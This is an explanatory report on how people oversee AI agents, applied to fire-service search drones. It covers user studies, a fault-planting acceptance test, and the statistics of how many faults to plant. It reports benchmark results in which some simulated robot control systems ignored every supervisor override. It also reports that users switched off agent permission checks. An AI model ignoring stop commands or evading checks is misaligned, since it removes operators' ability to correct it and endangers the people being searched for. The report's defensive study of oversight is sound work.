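In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for displays that would help people catch an agent's mistakes. They ran three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent uses a web browser.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

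In the third study, researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (Hedges' g of −0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). A company that measured only speed would have considered the display a success. These effect sizes are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

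Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to such agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on an agent lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from people who used AI to write essays or look up answers. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that people who supervise agents will lose skill over the long term. The evidence for lapses in attention is more direct.

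### An acceptance test

The fire service needs to know how its own operators perform with its own drones, and the way to find out is to plant faults. It could run the test as follows:

1. Record searches of a training site where the instructors know who is in each building, and replay them on the operators' real screens. Nobody gets hurt if an operator misses a fault in a replay.
2. Choose faults from the drones' known limits and from past incidents. These might include a survivor under a metal roof, a drone drifting towards a wire, and a camera picture that has frozen.
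3. Add behaviour that is correct but surprising. A drone might abandon a street halfway because its neighbour has already searched the rest, or mark a house as clear with its lights on because a crew has evacuated it.
4. Give the operator a normal workload, including phone calls, and let at least half an hour pass before the first planted fault.
5. Tell operators that some exercises contain planted faults, but not which exercises or what kind of fault.
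6. Follow each override until the drone is in a safe state, using a real drone over empty ground for some of the faults.
7. Ask operators what they saw, what they expected the drone to do and how sure they were, and then show them the truth.

The third step prevents an operator from getting a perfect score by stopping every drone that behaves oddly. The electricity figure in Beck and colleagues' experiment shows how badly people can do on such cases.

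| Measure | How to score it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed overrides | Wrong decisions the operator let stand, divided by all wrong decisions | Leaving out faults the operator never opened |
| Wrong overrides | Right decisions the operator overruled, divided by all right decisions | Testing only routine decisions |
| Response time | Time from when the fault is visible until the drone is safe | Averaging only the successful overrides |
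| Compliance | Overrides the drone carried out, divided by overrides sent | Counting a receipt as compliance |

The fire service needs the first two rates for the break-even condition, and should report them separately for each type of fault.

Small failure rates at each step of an override add up. If the operator notices 90% of faults, sends the command in time for 90% of those, and the drone carries out 95% of commands, the override works only 77% of the time. Separate tests of the operator and the drone could each produce a respectable result without revealing this lower combined rate.

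### Measuring whether the agent obeys

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, offer measures for the agent's side of the test. Their benchmark includes 25 scenarios in which a simulated supervisor interrupts a simulated household robot in the middle of a task. The supervisor may stop the robot, change its constraints or end a chain of actions. Four scores describe the response:

- The override detection rate is the share of overrides the robot registers.
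- The override compliance rate is the share it obeys.
- The override response latency is how long it takes to respond.
- The override integrity rate reflects whether the robot keeps the state of its task consistent.

Qin and colleagues tried the benchmark on four simplified control systems.

| How the system chooses actions | Detected | Obeyed | Latency | Integrity | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
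| By which action looks most feasible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| By task success alone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| By writing its own code as it goes | 56% | 40% | 0.84 | 100% | 92% |
| By task success, with a filter for rules and overrides | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 52% |

The two systems that ignored every override have the best possible latency and integrity scores, because they never responded. The fire service should therefore calculate those two scores only for overrides that the drone detected. Detection and compliance also need separate scores, because the code-writing system detected 14 of the 25 overrides but obeyed only 10.

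The obedient system completed only 52% of its tasks, partly because it stopped when the supervisor told it to. A supplier that ranked its robots by completed tasks would therefore favour those that ignore commands to stop.

These results show that the scores can distinguish between designs. They don't predict how well a real drone will obey an operator, because Qin and colleagues wrote simplified versions of all four systems and no person took part in the overrides.

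### How many faults to plant

To claim with 95% confidence that an operator would catch at least 90% of faults like those in the test, the fire service would need the operator to catch all of 29 planted faults. An operator who catches exactly 90%, each independently of the others, has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of catching all *n* planted faults, which is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. An operator with a catch rate below 90% therefore has less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. To claim a catch rate of at least 95%, the service would need 59 faults, all caught, and for 99% it would need 299.

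A test that allows no misses fails many good operators. The service can allow one or two misses and keep the same 95% confidence by planting more faults:

| Faults planted | Misses allowed | Chance of passing for an operator who catches 95% | Chance of passing for an operator who catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |

A failed test therefore doesn't show that an operator catches fewer than 90% of faults, only that the service has not yet shown otherwise.

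The claim applies only to faults like those in the test, so catching 29 easy faults proves very little about harder ones. Suppose an operator catches 99% of easy faults, such as a drone flying in circles, but only 30% of hard ones, such as a drone missing a survivor under a metal roof. This operator has a 75% chance of catching all 29 easy faults. If half of the drones' real faults are hard, the same operator will catch fewer than 65% of all real faults. Beck and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap between typing errors and rule errors.

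Mixing the types of fault helps, but it doesn't support a claim about each type. If the 29 faults include seven hard ones and the operator catches all seven, the service can be 95% confident only that the operator would catch at least about 65% of hard faults. To claim 90% for each of four types, it would need 29 faults of each type, or 116 in total.

The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent, which is hard to arrange. An operator who is distracted for two minutes may miss three in a row. After the first planted fault, an operator will start looking for the next, so later faults are less of a surprise. The Volvo researchers avoided this by ending each drive with a single event. A fire service with 12 operators can't get 29 results from one surprise fault each, but it can spread the faults over many ordinary exercises.

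A test with realistically spaced faults takes a long time. If 5% of marks are wrong, the operator has to review 580 marks to encounter 29 wrong ones, which takes nearly ten hours at one mark a minute. If the operator reviews only the doubtful quarter, where 16% of the marks are wrong in the earlier example, about 180 marks are enough. This takes three hours, but the result covers only doubtful marks. Packing the faults closer together would save time but teach the operator to expect them.

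### Drills and manual practice

A test result goes out of date as operators' skills fade and the drones change. Airlines have dealt with fading skills for decades. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes two of their methods: training pilots in how each mode of automation works and can fail, and encouraging them to fly by hand from time to time.

Search operators need the equivalent practice in flying a drone away from a hazard by hand and in reading roof pictures. They should sometimes read the pictures before they see the drone's mark.

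None of the experiments described here establishes how often to hold drills. The fire service can find out by testing half of its operators three months after training and the other half after six. If the second group is clearly slower or misses more, six months between drills is too long.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them before their attention fades. Rotation is sensible, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A fresh operator facing the same stream of requests would still miss most of the dangerous ones, so cutting the number of requests is probably more useful than rotating operators.

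### A log of disagreements

The fire service should log every disagreement between an operator and a drone. Each entry should include the drone's decision and confidence level, what the operator saw and did, whether the drone followed the operator's command, and what turned out to be true. The last item takes the most work because somebody has to add it after the search. Without it, people reviewing the log can't tell whether a disagreement led to a rescue or a needless second flight.

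Some agents record too little to support such a log. In EmbodiedGovBench's forbidden-action scenarios, three of the four systems kept none of the required records of whether an action was permitted.

Even a complete log of disagreements contains no missed overrides, because the operator agreed with the drone in those cases. The service has to look for them among the accepted marks. In the earlier example, the operator reviews 1,000 marks and leaves 870 in place, of which 15 are wrong. A second search of 100 accepted marks, chosen at random, would find fewer than two errors on average. Measuring missed overrides with replays takes less work, but random searches can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

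The log should also separate marks that the operator checked and accepted from marks that took effect because the veto time ran out. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If the supplier retrained the drones on the log and treated every unchallenged mark as correct, it would be training them on errors that operators had missed.

### Signs that the team needs a redesign

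More training is the right response when one operator misses a fault that the others catch. If most trained operators miss it, the problem is in the design, and disciplining them would put them in a moral crumple zone. Several other results also call for a redesign:

- The average response is fast enough, but the slowest tenth are too late. The drone should pause by itself at that kind of hazard.
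- Operators approve nearly everything, including the planted faults. The drones should ask fewer questions and give operators a real choice in each.
- Overrides in one condition, such as night flights, are mostly wrong. Operators need better information there, or a higher threshold for overruling.
- A software update changes how often the drones are wrong, or which mistakes they make. The old test no longer applies.
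- Operators find ways to avoid being asked.

The last of these was common among Claude Code's users. By June 2026, almost half of its command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users still formally had final authority, but they had weakened or removed the checks meant to help them use it.

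In Anthropic's redesign, the automatic filter does the routine checking. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that answering a long series of requests is a poor way to review them. Reviewing a plan may work better, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but the experiment didn't test plan review.

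If no affordable design lets a fire service's operators pass the test for some type of fault, the service should stop counting them as a safeguard against that fault. For example, if operators can't spot survivors under metal roofs, the drones should leave those buildings unmarked, and a ground crew should search them.
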